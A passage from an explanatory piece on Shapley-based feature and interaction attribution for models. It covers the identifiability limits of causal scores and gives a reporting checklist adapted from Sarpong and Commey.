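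Unmeasured common causes can make v(S) impossible to determine from observed data. Witter and colleagues prove that if the n single-feature interventions are identifiable, so are all 2^n coalitions, so an analyst needs to check only the n interventions. They also extend their method to Shapley interaction indices. But the causal graph has to come from domain knowledge or a separate discovery method, and if it is wrong, the causal scores can be wrong too.

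### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that score single features. Adapted to interactions, a report should state:

- the model, the input and the exact output explained, such as a probability or its log-odds
- what counts as a feature, and any grouping
- the masking rule and baseline, with v(∅) and v(*N*)
- the index and the order k
- how many model calls the analysis used, how it chose the coalitions, and the standard errors of the scores
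- how many scores it computed, how many it shows, and what the hidden ones add up to
- the result of a planted test
- R² on new masks, how those masks were drawn, and the error on the full input
- which findings changed with another baseline, k or grouping
- whether the claims concern the model's output, its internal workings or the world, with the evidence for either of the last two
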